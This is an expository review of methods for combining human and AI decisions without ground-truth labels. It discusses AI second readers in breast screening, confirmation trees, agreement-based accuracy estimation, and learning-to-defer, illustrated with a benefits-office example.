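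An AI could also repeat the same mistake across a whole country, whereas one radiologist's blind spot affects only the scans that radiologist reads. Only 0.9 per cent of the images used to train Google's AI came from Siemens machines, which make up 16 per cent of the machines in the NHS programme. In the arbitration study, sensitivity on Siemens scans was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two people. The difference may be chance, because it is based on only 35 cancers, but a programme would want to rule out such a weakness before its radiologists stopped reading scans.

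The rules in 2026 mostly don't allow full delegation. The NHS programme requires two human readers, as Kelly and colleagues explain, so even using AI as the second reader would mean changing national guidelines. In Germany's programme, two radiologists read each scan independently. In the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (*ESR Essentials*), Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) describe AI as an optional aid that radiologists may overrule without giving a reason. They accept that it could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided the programme keeps monitoring its results. Ciurescu and colleagues support AI for triage and second reading, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

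This caution seems reasonable for now. MASAI's triage workflow cuts reading by 44 per cent, keeps a radiologist on every scan and is supported by interval-cancer results. A programme could start with that workflow, then use outcomes among its own low-risk women to decide whether the one remaining reader adds anything.

England is taking a similar step with EDITH, a £10 million trial launched on 23 November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as a test of whether software can replace the second reader. If the last women join in late 2029, their three years of follow-up will end in late 2032.

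## Combining independent human and AI judgments

When AI replaces the second reader in breast screening, a person and the AI judge the same scan separately, and other people settle their disagreements. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this procedure. A person and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

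In the benefits office, an officer and a model would each mark a claim as overpaid or proper, and a second officer would read only the claims they disagree on. The office can run this rule without ground-truth labels because the rule has no weights to learn from past results, but it needs labels to find out whether the rule gets more claims right than the model alone.

### The arithmetic when errors are independent

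Suppose officers are right about 80 per cent of claims and the model about 85 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 claims:

| First officer | Model | Claims | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 680 | 680 |
| right | wrong | 120 | 96 |
| wrong | right | 170 | 136 |
| wrong | wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All claims | | 1,000 | 912 |

The rule is right 91.2 per cent of the time, which is better than the officers or the model alone, so it achieves complementarity. The second officer reads the 290 claims in the middle two rows, or 29 per cent. If h is the officers' accuracy and m is the model's, the general formula is:

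accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The office could instead have two officers judge every claim and a third break ties. Their decisions would be right 89.6 per cent of the time, and each claim would take an average of 2.32 officers, compared with 1.29 under the rule.

The rule overrules the model only when both officers disagree with it, so it beats the model alone only if two officers who agree are more reliable than the model. If each officer is 80 per cent accurate, the chance that two who agree are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. A model that is right 96 per cent of the time would do better without them. If the officers were only 70 per cent accurate, that chance would fall to just under 85 per cent, and even the model in this example would do slightly better alone.

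### How shared errors shrink the gain

Independence is an optimistic assumption when officers and the model work from the same file. Suppose some files contain a forged payslip that misleads both the officers and the model, while their errors on the other files are independent. The officers are still right on 80 per cent of all claims and the model on 85 per cent.

| Files that fool everyone | Rule's accuracy | Gain over the model alone | Claims that need a second officer |
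|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.2% | 6.2 points | 29% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 5.0 points | 22% |
| 10% | 87.9% | 2.9 points | 14% |
| 15% | 84.7% | −0.3 points | 5% |

In the last row, the forgeries account for all of the model's errors. The officers can't correct any of these errors, but they still occasionally overrule the model when it is right. There are also fewer tie-breaks as the officers and the model share more errors, which an office could easily mistake for a sign that both are doing well.

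Officers can also share errors with each other but not with the model. Suppose they trained together, and on half of all claims the second officer simply gives the same answer as the first. When the first officer is wrong, the second corrects the mistake 40 per cent of the time instead of 80. The rule's accuracy falls to 85.6 per cent, barely better than the model alone.

### Six datasets with known answers

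Berger and colleagues tested the rule by simulating it on six existing datasets in which people and an AI had judged the same cases separately. They paired up people's answers and placed the AI's answer between the two in each pair.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over three people voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 points |
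| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | 7.9 points |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 online participants | 2.3 points |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 online participants | 10.4 points |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online participants | 4.5 points |

The rule also needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments than the three-person vote, and it beat votes among 15 people. But full delegation to the AI was the most accurate option in all six datasets. Berger and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for fields where law, ethics or public trust requires a person to approve each decision.

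In five of the six datasets, people's answers correlated more strongly with each other's than with the AI's. This helps explain both results. When people tend to answer alike, adding an AI to the group is more useful than adding another person, but a second person is a weaker check on the first.

Berger and colleagues also had to choose the score above which the AI would answer "yes", and they picked the one that made the rule most accurate. The results held up when they chose the cut-off on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. Both methods required knowing the correct answers.

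An office without labels would have to guess the cut-off, and the choice matters a lot. At one extreme, the model always answers "proper", so a claim counts as overpaid only if both officers say so. At the other, the model always answers "overpaid", so one officer's suspicion is enough. If each officer independently catches 80 per cent of overpaid claims and wrongly flags 20 per cent of proper ones, the first setting catches 64 per cent and wrongly flags 4 per cent, while the second catches 96 per cent but wrongly flags 36 per cent.

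### Separate judgments or AI advice

Most organisations that combine people and AI show the AI's answer to a person, who then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with the confirmation tree on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, reading colonoscopy images, spotting fake hotel reviews and false headlines, and predicting rearrest.

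The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 5.3). In four datasets, the individual interval includes zero. The comparison somewhat favours the tree because it used a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, while the advised person worked alone.

The gain comes from how each method handles disagreement. In round numbers, out of 1,000 cases:

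| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 | 130 |
| Right after the person sees the AI's advice | 71 (34%) | 104 (80%) |
| Right after a tie-break | 149 (71%) | 61 (47%) |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from bad advice, but they also rejected about two-thirds of the good advice. Tie-breakers had no first answer to keep. Per 1,000 cases, they got 78 more right than advised people in the first column and 43 fewer in the second, a net gain of 35.

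The tree therefore did about 12 points worse than advised people when the AI was wrong. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. If the gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53 per cent. An organisation that doesn't collect labels might not notice such a fall.

Explaining the AI's advice usually didn't make people as accurate as the tree. Across 16 versions with explanations or other extra information, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved hotel reviews. People judging the reviews alone were right 51 per cent of the time, so tie-breaking was little better than chance, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. When people saw the AI's answer and knew how accurate the AI was, they were 6 percentage points more accurate than the tree,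 but always accepting the AI's answer would have been more accurate still.

How well the tree performs also depends heavily on who breaks the ties. With tie-breakers from the most accurate third of people, it beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and 5.6 points for the strongest. With tie-breakers from the least accurate third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. Berger and colleagues sensibly suggest saving the most accurate people for tie-breaking. But they could identify them only from cases with known answers, and an office without labels would have to go by seniority or reputation.

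Both studies also took their tie-breaking judgments from people who didn't know the case was contested, whereas a real tie-breaker would know. In the British breast-screening study, arbiters overruled many correct AI warnings, so results in practice could be worse than these simulations suggest.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An office without ground-truth labels can still count how often its officers and model agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from such data. They were considering patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable.

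The simplest version needs three raters whose errors are independent and symmetric, meaning each rater is as likely to misjudge an overpaid claim as a proper one. If a rater scores +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, the rater's average score is a = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Two raters agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. Multiplying their scores therefore gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Let E₁₂ be the share of claims on which raters 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

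E₁₂ = a₁a₂, E₁₃ = a₁a₃, E₂₃ = a₂a₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only a₁:

a₁ = √(E₁₂E₁₃/E₂₃)

*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this formula to combine several unreliable sources of training labels. To check the formula, suppose one rater is an officer who is right 80 per cent of the time, another is a model that is right 85 per cent of the time, and the third is a trainee who is right 70 per cent of the time. Their values of a are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4.

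| Pair | Agree | Disagree | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and model | 71% | 29% | 0.42 |
| Officer and trainee | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |
| Model and trainee | 64% | 36% | 0.28 |

For the officer, a₁ = √(0.42 × 0.24/0.28) = √0.36 = 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80 per cent. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the model and 0.4 for the trainee, or accuracies of 85 and 70 per cent. The office therefore recovers all three accuracies without any ground-truth labels.

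The method still has to assume that most of the raters beat chance. Raters who were right only 20, 15 and 30 per cent of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as raters who were right 80, 85 and 70 per cent of the time. This assumption is usually safe, but weak raters also widen the error bound. In *Fast and Three-rious*, the bound grows with the fifth power of 1/a, where a is the weakest rater's accuracy minus their error rate. If the trainee's accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent, a would halve from 0.4 to 0.2 and the bound would be 32 times as wide.

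In practice, raters often make one kind of error more than another. An officer might miss many overpayments but rarely suspect an honest household. Dawid and Skene's method allows for this by giving each rater separate error rates for each true answer, which it estimates by repeating two steps.

The first step uses the current error rates to estimate the chance that each claim was overpaid. Suppose the officer and the trainee label a claim "overpaid" and the model labels it "proper". If half of all claims are overpaid and the accuracies are as above, the weight for "overpaid" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.042 and the weight for "proper" is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.0255. Dividing 0.042 by the sum of the two weights gives a 62 per cent chance of overpayment. The second step recalculates every rater's error rates, counting this claim as 0.62 of an overpaid claim and 0.38 of a proper one. The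 two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Three raters provide just enough information to estimate seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of claims that are overpaid. The raters' yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give only seven independent numbers because they must add up to 100 per cent. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven, so the office has no information left to test whether the raters' errors are independent.

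*Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that a related method works for lopsided errors, but the proof requires knowing the true share of each answer in advance. A benefits office would normally need a random audit to learn those shares.

### Errors that agreement can't reveal

Suppose 10 per cent of an office's claims include a forged payslip, and the officer, the model and the trainee all wrongly mark those claims as proper. On the other claims, each is as accurate as before, and their errors are independent. A second office has no forgeries, but 10 per cent of its claims are so plainly proper that all three raters get them right.

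| Rater | True accuracy, office with forgeries | True accuracy, office with easy claims | Estimate from agreement in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 72% | 82% | 83% |
| Model | 76.5% | 86.5% | 86% |
| Trainee | 63% | 73% | 74% |

The two offices have identical ratings, so any method that uses only ratings must give the same estimates for both. The estimates are about right in the office with easy claims and about 10 points too high in the office with forgeries. Adding a fourth rater who is fooled by the same forgeries wouldn't reveal the difference.

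A small number of labels would settle the question. The three raters are unanimous on about 54 per cent of files in both offices. In the office with forgeries, 20 per cent of those unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 1.5 per cent in the other. If each office checked 50 randomly chosen unanimous answers against employers' own records, the office with forgeries would find about ten errors and the other would usually find none or one.

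Errors shared by only some of the raters can be even more misleading. Suppose two officers are each right 80 per cent of the time, and the second repeats the first's answer on half of all claims, as before. A model is independently right 85 per cent of the time. The officers agree with each other on 84 per cent of claims, but each agrees with the model on only 71 per cent. The formula then estimates the officers' accuracy at 91 per cent and the model's at 75 per cent. An office that relied on these estimates would conclude that its officers were much more accurate than the model, when they are less accurate.

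This danger is realistic because people's answers often resembled each other's in the six datasets. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises an earlier use of agreement rates on similar grounds, since the correlation between two classifiers' errors is a separate unknown from each one's error rate. Agreement also can't be used to check expert judgments about patients in a coma, where experts disagree about outcomes nobody can observe.

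### Experiments on human-AI combinations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that human-AI combinations do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the results. Both papers measure differences in performance in standard deviations.

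| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95 per cent interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People did better with AI than without it in both analyses. The two sets of papers hardly overlap, so the 2026 analysis is a real replication. But only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so it has much less evidence on how people with AI compare with the better of the two working alone. In that comparison, the average loss was 0.20 after excluding eight outlying experiments.

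These averages mainly concern AI as an adviser, so they provide little evidence about the confirmation tree. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

In the 2024 data, combining people and AI produced an average gain of 0.46 where people were stronger and an average loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger. One experiment in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

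Combining human and AI judgments can be a reasonable hedge even when the combination is less accurate than the better of the two. Without labels to show whether the human or the AI is more accurate, an organisation might as well choose between them at random. Its expected accuracy on the hotel reviews would then be 64 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the combination.

Individual studies also vary widely around the average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone was right 71 per cent of the time, and people working with it did better. They improved on their own results even for questions the model couldn't solve.

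Labels may matter during the work as well as in testing. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases in which participants never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions that gave participants those answers.

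When participants saw explanations of the AI's advice but not the right answers, human-AI combinations did 0.31 worse than the better of the human or AI alone. When they saw both, combinations did 0.30 better, although the interval for that estimate includes zero. No experiment had varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could account for this. If feedback is the cause, organisations without labels are in an especially poor position to use AI advice, since their staff can't learn when it is wrong.

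### Overlapping information and the prediction of automation

A person can also misuse advice by treating the AI's evidence as new when it isn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do, using independent evidence, it is 83 per cent. But if the AI repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5 per cent.

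Their model describes a person who makes this mistake, known as correlation neglect. The person is estimating an unknown number, such as how much a household was overpaid. The strength of the person's evidence is τ_H, the strength of the AI's is τ_A, and τ₀ is the strength of what everyone knew beforehand. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared errors are:

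person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

person advised by AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the cost of the overlap, including the double counting. With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1 and an overlap of 0.6, the errors are:

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Person alone | Advised person | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.556 |
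| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

Advice from a weak AI makes the person slightly worse, advice from a stronger one helps, and an AI with a strength above about 1.2 does best alone. If the overlap is below one-half, advice always improves on the person alone. If the overlap is above three-quarters, the advised person is never the best option with these strengths. Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't.

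The second condition is essential because people who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something to the AI's evidence, so full delegation would never be the best choice in this model. Training, or software that separates the AI's new evidence from what the person already knows, could therefore delay automation.

To do best alone, the AI also has to keep gaining evidence, but the model gives it only a limited pool. If the overlap is only 0.2, the AI has to reach a strength of about 3.1. If it runs out of accessible evidence at 2, its error is 0.33 and the advised person's is 0.30, so the person stays ahead permanently. This could happen in jobs where people learn a lot from visits and conversations that nobody records.

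The model compares only a person, an AI and a person who receives the AI's advice, so its prediction doesn't directly cover rules that combine separate judgments. Such a rule could correct for the overlap, but its designers would need cases with known answers to measure it. The confirmation tree avoids that requirement by giving every vote the same weight. As a result, two officers who are each 80 per cent accurate can overrule an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, even though the AI is usually right when both disagree with it.

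## Routing cases between a model and the experts who label them

The confirmation tree gives every vote the same weight on every case, even where the AI is much better or much worse than people. Learned deferral instead chooses one decision-maker for each case. For example, an office trains a model to predict whether a claim was overpaid, and a router that either accepts the model's answer or passes the claim to an officer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained the two parts together so that the model would adapt to the expert it works with.

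### The loss and the ideal rule

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give the loss for any number of experts. With one officer, it is:

loss = [h ≠ y] × [model decides] + [m ≠ y] × [officer decides]

Here h is the model's answer, m is the officer's and y is the true one. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so the average loss is the error rate of the whole system. It is lowest when the party more likely to be right decides each kind of claim. The ideal rule is therefore to defer if:

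P(m = y | x) > the largest P(y = k | x)

The left side is the officer's chance of being right about a claim with features x. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer k, which is the model's chance of being right if its probabilities are accurate.

| Kind of claim | Chance of overpayment | Model's chance of being right | Officer's chance of being right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
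| Steady wage | 5% | 95% | 90% | model |
| Several part-time jobs | 60% | 60% | 80% | officer |
| Self-employed | 45% | 55% | 50% | model |

The model is least certain about self-employed people (last row), but the officer does even worse on them, so the office shouldn't pass on every case the model is unsure about. If the officer's time matters too, the office should defer only when the officer's advantage is large enough to justify that time.

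A computer can't easily minimise this loss directly, because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag's smoother substitute treats "defer" as an extra answer alongside "overpaid" and "proper". The system gives the three answers probabilities q that add up to 1, and training minimises:

−log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

Each training claim raises the score of the true answer, and also the score of "defer" if the officer was right. Montreuil and colleagues show that the resulting scores rank the options correctly but aren't the probabilities of being right. For the claims with several part-time jobs, the true probabilities of 0.6 (overpaid), 0.4 (proper) and 0.8 (the officer is right) become scores of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. If the office hires a second officer with the same ability, the first officer's score drops to 0.31, though that officer's accuracy hasn't changed. Montreuil and colleagues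 therefore propose estimating each expert's accuracy separately.

The true answer y appears in both terms of each loss and on both sides of the ideal rule. Without y, the office can learn how often an officer would call a certain kind of claim overpaid and how often the model's prediction would match the officer's, but not how often either is right.

The office could use the officers' answers as y, but then the officers are right 100 per cent of the time by definition, and the ideal rule never chooses the model for its accuracy. If each deferral is penalised a tenth as much as an error, the system will automate the claims on which it can predict an officer's answer with at least 90 per cent accuracy. That may save a lot of time, but the system hasn't learned which claims the model decides better than the officers do.

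### Missing answers and missing truth

Several methods are meant to train a deferral system with fewer labels, but most of the labels they omit are the experts' answers. Standard training requires every expert to answer every training case. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) allows many of those answers to be missing. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating unknown values and updating its models.

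They averaged accuracy across every possible split of work between the model and the experts. On tissue images with two experts and 70 per cent of the experts' answers missing, their method scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for a simple method that chooses only among experts who answered. On everyday photographs with simulated experts, the scores were 71.2 and 67.7. But their method still needs a true label for every training case.

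The method can also limit how much work each expert gets. In a test with three experts, one of whom was right 99 per cent of the time, the system without limits sent that person 46 per cent of all cases. Dividing the work about evenly lowered accuracy from 97.4 to 96.4 per cent. An office might accept that loss to avoid exhausting its best expert, whose accuracy could fall with overwork.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a system that needs as few as 20 answers from each expert. The system predicts whether the expert would get each remaining case right. If it predicts a right answer, it fills in the true label as the expert's answer, and otherwise it fills in a random wrong one. Filling in either answer requires knowing the true label.

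*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) replaces the trained router with conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a list of plausible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. If the list has one answer, the model decides. If it has several, such as melanoma and a harmless mole, the case goes to the expert best at telling them apart. In a test on skin images, each simulated expert had to label 840 cases instead of 8,000. But developers still need cases with known answers to set the length of the lists and to measure the experts.

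Known outcomes can make even an inaccurate expert useful. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, consider a weather forecaster who tracks daily changes well but always predicts too high a temperature. Their system learns to correct each expert's answers and to judge whether the corrected answer is worth its price. In four tests, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. The system receives the true outcome after every round, which is realistic for tomorrow's weather. Without outcomes, if a forecaster predicted a higher temperature than a model, nobody could tell whether the forecaster was too high or the model too low.

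### Paying for an expert's answer

A system can learn without seeing outcomes if it has an expert who is always right. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) gives the example of an apprentice doctor who diagnoses patients as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. For each patient, the system can accept the apprentice's diagnosis, replace it with its own or pay for a senior doctor's opinion. It learns only from the senior doctor's answers.

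Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 1, overruling the apprentice costs 0.1 and asking the senior doctor costs 0.45. The apprentice says "mildly impaired", but the model gives that a probability of 30 per cent and "at risk" a probability of 60 per cent. The expected costs are:

- accept: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- overrule: (1 − 0.6) + 0.1 = 0.5
- ask: 0.45

Asking has the lowest loss here. If the model had given "at risk" 70 per cent, overruling would have had a loss of 0.4, and the system would have gone ahead without any check on whether it was right. A model that is confident but wrong about some type of patient can therefore repeat its mistake indefinitely.

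Jarrett and colleagues fix this by reducing the penalty for asking according to how much the model is likely to learn from the answer. The penalty starts low and approaches its full value as the model improves. In simulations on Alzheimer's records, they altered the apprentices' diagnoses at random with probability one-half. Over 2,000 patients, the rule that always picked the option with the lowest penalty, with no reduction for asking, accepted an average of 305 wrong diagnoses, while the version with the reduction accepted 90. A rule that asked about as often, but without considering which patients would be most informative, accepted 128.

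This is a good way to ration a scarce expert's time. But the method treats the senior doctor's diagnosis as the truth, so if the senior doctor regularly misses a rare form of dementia, the system learns to miss it too, and those misses aren't counted as errors.

### When fallible experts supply all the labels

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) describes a "closed" pipeline, in which the people who take deferred cases also label the training data, and all of them can make mistakes. For example, a company might have a few employees screen job applicants until a classifier has learned enough to handle most applicants.

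The router gives each expert, and the classifier, a weight that depends on the case. Training repeats these steps:

1. Collect answers from everyone, or from a small committee drawn according to the weights.
2. Treat the majority answer as the true label.
3. Raise the weights of those who gave that answer and lower the others.
4. Retrain the classifier on the new labels.

In practice, the pipeline can do the last two steps in batches.

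A biased majority of experts can skew a system trained on the experts' own answers. Suppose three-quarters of the experts are always right about applicants from group B but only guess about group A, while the rest are always right about A and guess about B. An expert chosen at random is right about 87.5 per cent of group B and 62.5 per cent of group A. Keswani and colleagues prove that this training doesn't reduce the gap.

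The proposed solution is to start with some knowledge of who is good at what. A company could give engineers more weight on engineering applicants, and a social network could give moderators more weight on posts in their own dialect. The starting weights don't have to be very accurate. But for the method to discover a good expert whose starting weight is too low for a group of cases, experts who are accurate on that group must already hold more than half of the total weight. One suggested way to set the weights is to label a few posts by hand and check each moderator against them, but this requires collecting a small set of ground-truth labels.

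In the first test, each of two simulated experts was always right about points of one colour and right 20 per cent of the time about points of the other. In one run, accuracy was 92 per cent with starting weights of 0.6 for the right expert and 0.4 for the wrong one. With equal weights, accuracy was 60 per cent.

The second test used 25,000 Twitter posts and 40 simulated moderators, of whom 30 were better at standard English and 10 at African-American English. When the starting weights favoured just two suitable moderators for each dialect, accuracy was 82 or 83 per cent, depending on the version of the method, compared with 79 per cent for a randomly chosen committee. The gain is modest, given that results varied by several points between runs. Accuracy was also lower on the standard-English posts, although most of the moderators were better at those, so the test doesn't clearly demonstrate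 the bias the method is meant to correct.

The simulated moderators also made their mistakes at random. Real colleagues often make the same mistake, and then no set of weights will help. Suppose rent from a lodger stops counting as income, but none of an office's three officers hears about the change. They mark all 100 claims from households with lodgers as overpaid, though all 100 are proper. Each officer is right on 90 per cent of the other 900 claims, and no two are wrong on the same claim, so the majority is always right on those. A vendor's model follows the new rule and is right on every lodger claim and 95 per cent of the others.

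| | Lodger claims, true accuracy | Lodger claims, accuracy against the officers' majority | Other claims, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Model | 100% | 0% | 95% |

A router trained on the majority's labels will send the lodger claims to an officer and leave the rest to the model.

| Arrangement | Claims really right | Claims right according to the office |
|---|---|---|
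| Defer lodger claims to an officer | 855 | 955 |
| Full delegation to the model | 955 | 855 |

The office would choose the worse arrangement and believe it was 10 percentage points better. Someone who knows the current rules could find the mistake by checking 50 random claims, about five of which would involve lodgers.

Any method that learns only from the experts has this limit, including the expert-consistency method for child-protection hotlines and the LECOMH framework, which Bary and colleagues say can train on noisy expert labels alone.

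### Boundaries that people draw

People can also decide which cases to leave to a model. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this on content moderation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). A moderator writes keyword rules, and the model reports only comments that contain one of the keywords and that it predicts are toxic. For example, a moderator might trust the model on comments containing "you" after seeing that it can tell personal attacks from ordinary remarks. A keyword rule alone would report every comment with that word.

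The researchers recruited 240 online workers, who each wrote at least ten rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which didn't. In each half, some wrote plain keyword rules without a model. The others could search for a word and see the model's predictions, but not the model's accuracy.

The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. Letting the model act only within the workers' rules gave higher precision than the model alone on both sites. It also beat plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was much weaker. Some workers saw a list of the words the model relied on most. On Reddit, these workers' combined rules had lower precision than plain keyword rules, perhaps because the list led them to choose common swear words that Reddit users also use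 harmlessly.

The workers had no labels, but they could read a comment and judge whether it was toxic. The method suits tasks like this, where a person can recognise a right answer on sight. A benefits officer can't judge a claim this way if the file is wrong. The study also didn't measure how many toxic comments the rules didn't cover, and the system would take no action on those.

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose criteria for deciding whether each case goes to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician who sees the AI's result. They apply six factors to COBIx, an AI tool that classifies bowel biopsies as normal or as one of four abnormal types.

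| Factor | How it would work for bowel biopsies |
|---|---|
| Type of task | the AI handles only usable slides of the colon and rectum from adults |
| Clinical context | a pathologist handles patients with a history of transplants, who can have a rare condition the AI hasn't learned |
| Importance of the decision | a pathologist reviews anything the AI calls abnormal |
| AI's confidence | a pathologist reviews any slide the AI is unsure about |
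| Known AI errors | a pathologist handles suspected cases of conditions the AI tends to miss |
| Known human errors | not used, because pathologists' errors are too varied and poorly defined |

The AI would report a biopsy on its own only if it was confident that the slide was normal and the doctor who examined the bowel with a camera had also seen nothing wrong. Requiring both is a sensible safeguard because the camera examination provides evidence that isn't on the slide. Developers still need labels, though, because they have to check the confidence scores against known diagnoses and can list the AI's typical errors only after somebody has found them.

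The proposal hasn't had a trial, and the time savings may be small. Bowel biopsies make up about 10 per cent of laboratories' tissue samples, and 30 to 40 per cent of them are normal, so the AI could report at most 3 to 4 per cent of all samples on its own. Jia and colleagues point out that these are probably the quickest to read. They also worry that trainees would see too few normal biopsies to learn what normal looks like, and might then diagnose disease too often.

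### Can a model replace the labelling expert?

Experts are expensive, so an organisation might want a language model to supply the labels. The model's judgments would need to be about as good as the experts'. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research, where it can take months to learn whether an idea was good. Models had to pick which of several research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

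The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark includes only labels in which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way, so the model may be barely better than guessing.

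These labels are also proxies, because they record which proposal experts preferred, not which would have produced better research, so a model that disagrees with the experts could sometimes be right. Baig and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of how well models evaluate research, which is fair only to the extent that experts' preferences predict good research. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model wrote very little reasoning and had no web search. More time could improve both the labels and the model's answers.

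Keeping only confident labels makes the test cleaner but leaves out many of the cases on which experts disagree. When more than one answer is reasonable, comparing a model with the majority can be misleading. Suppose moderators rate 100 comments under a policy that doesn't say whether sarcasm counts as hostile. Thirty comments are sarcastic, and most moderators call them hostile, though all agree that either answer is defensible. The other 70 comments are clear. One model calls all the sarcastic comments harmless and gets every clear comment right. Another agrees with the majority on the sarcastic comments but gets 14 of the clear ones wrong.

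| | Matches the majority's answer | Gives an answer that moderators accept |
|---|---|---|
| Model that calls sarcasm harmless | 70% | 100% |
| Model that calls sarcasm hostile | 86% | 86% |

A company that tests models against the majority would pick the second model, which makes 14 real mistakes, over the first, which makes none. It could avoid this by asking moderators to mark every answer they would accept instead of just one. It could also measure how often each moderator agrees with the others, since a model shouldn't have to agree with moderators more often than they agree with each other.

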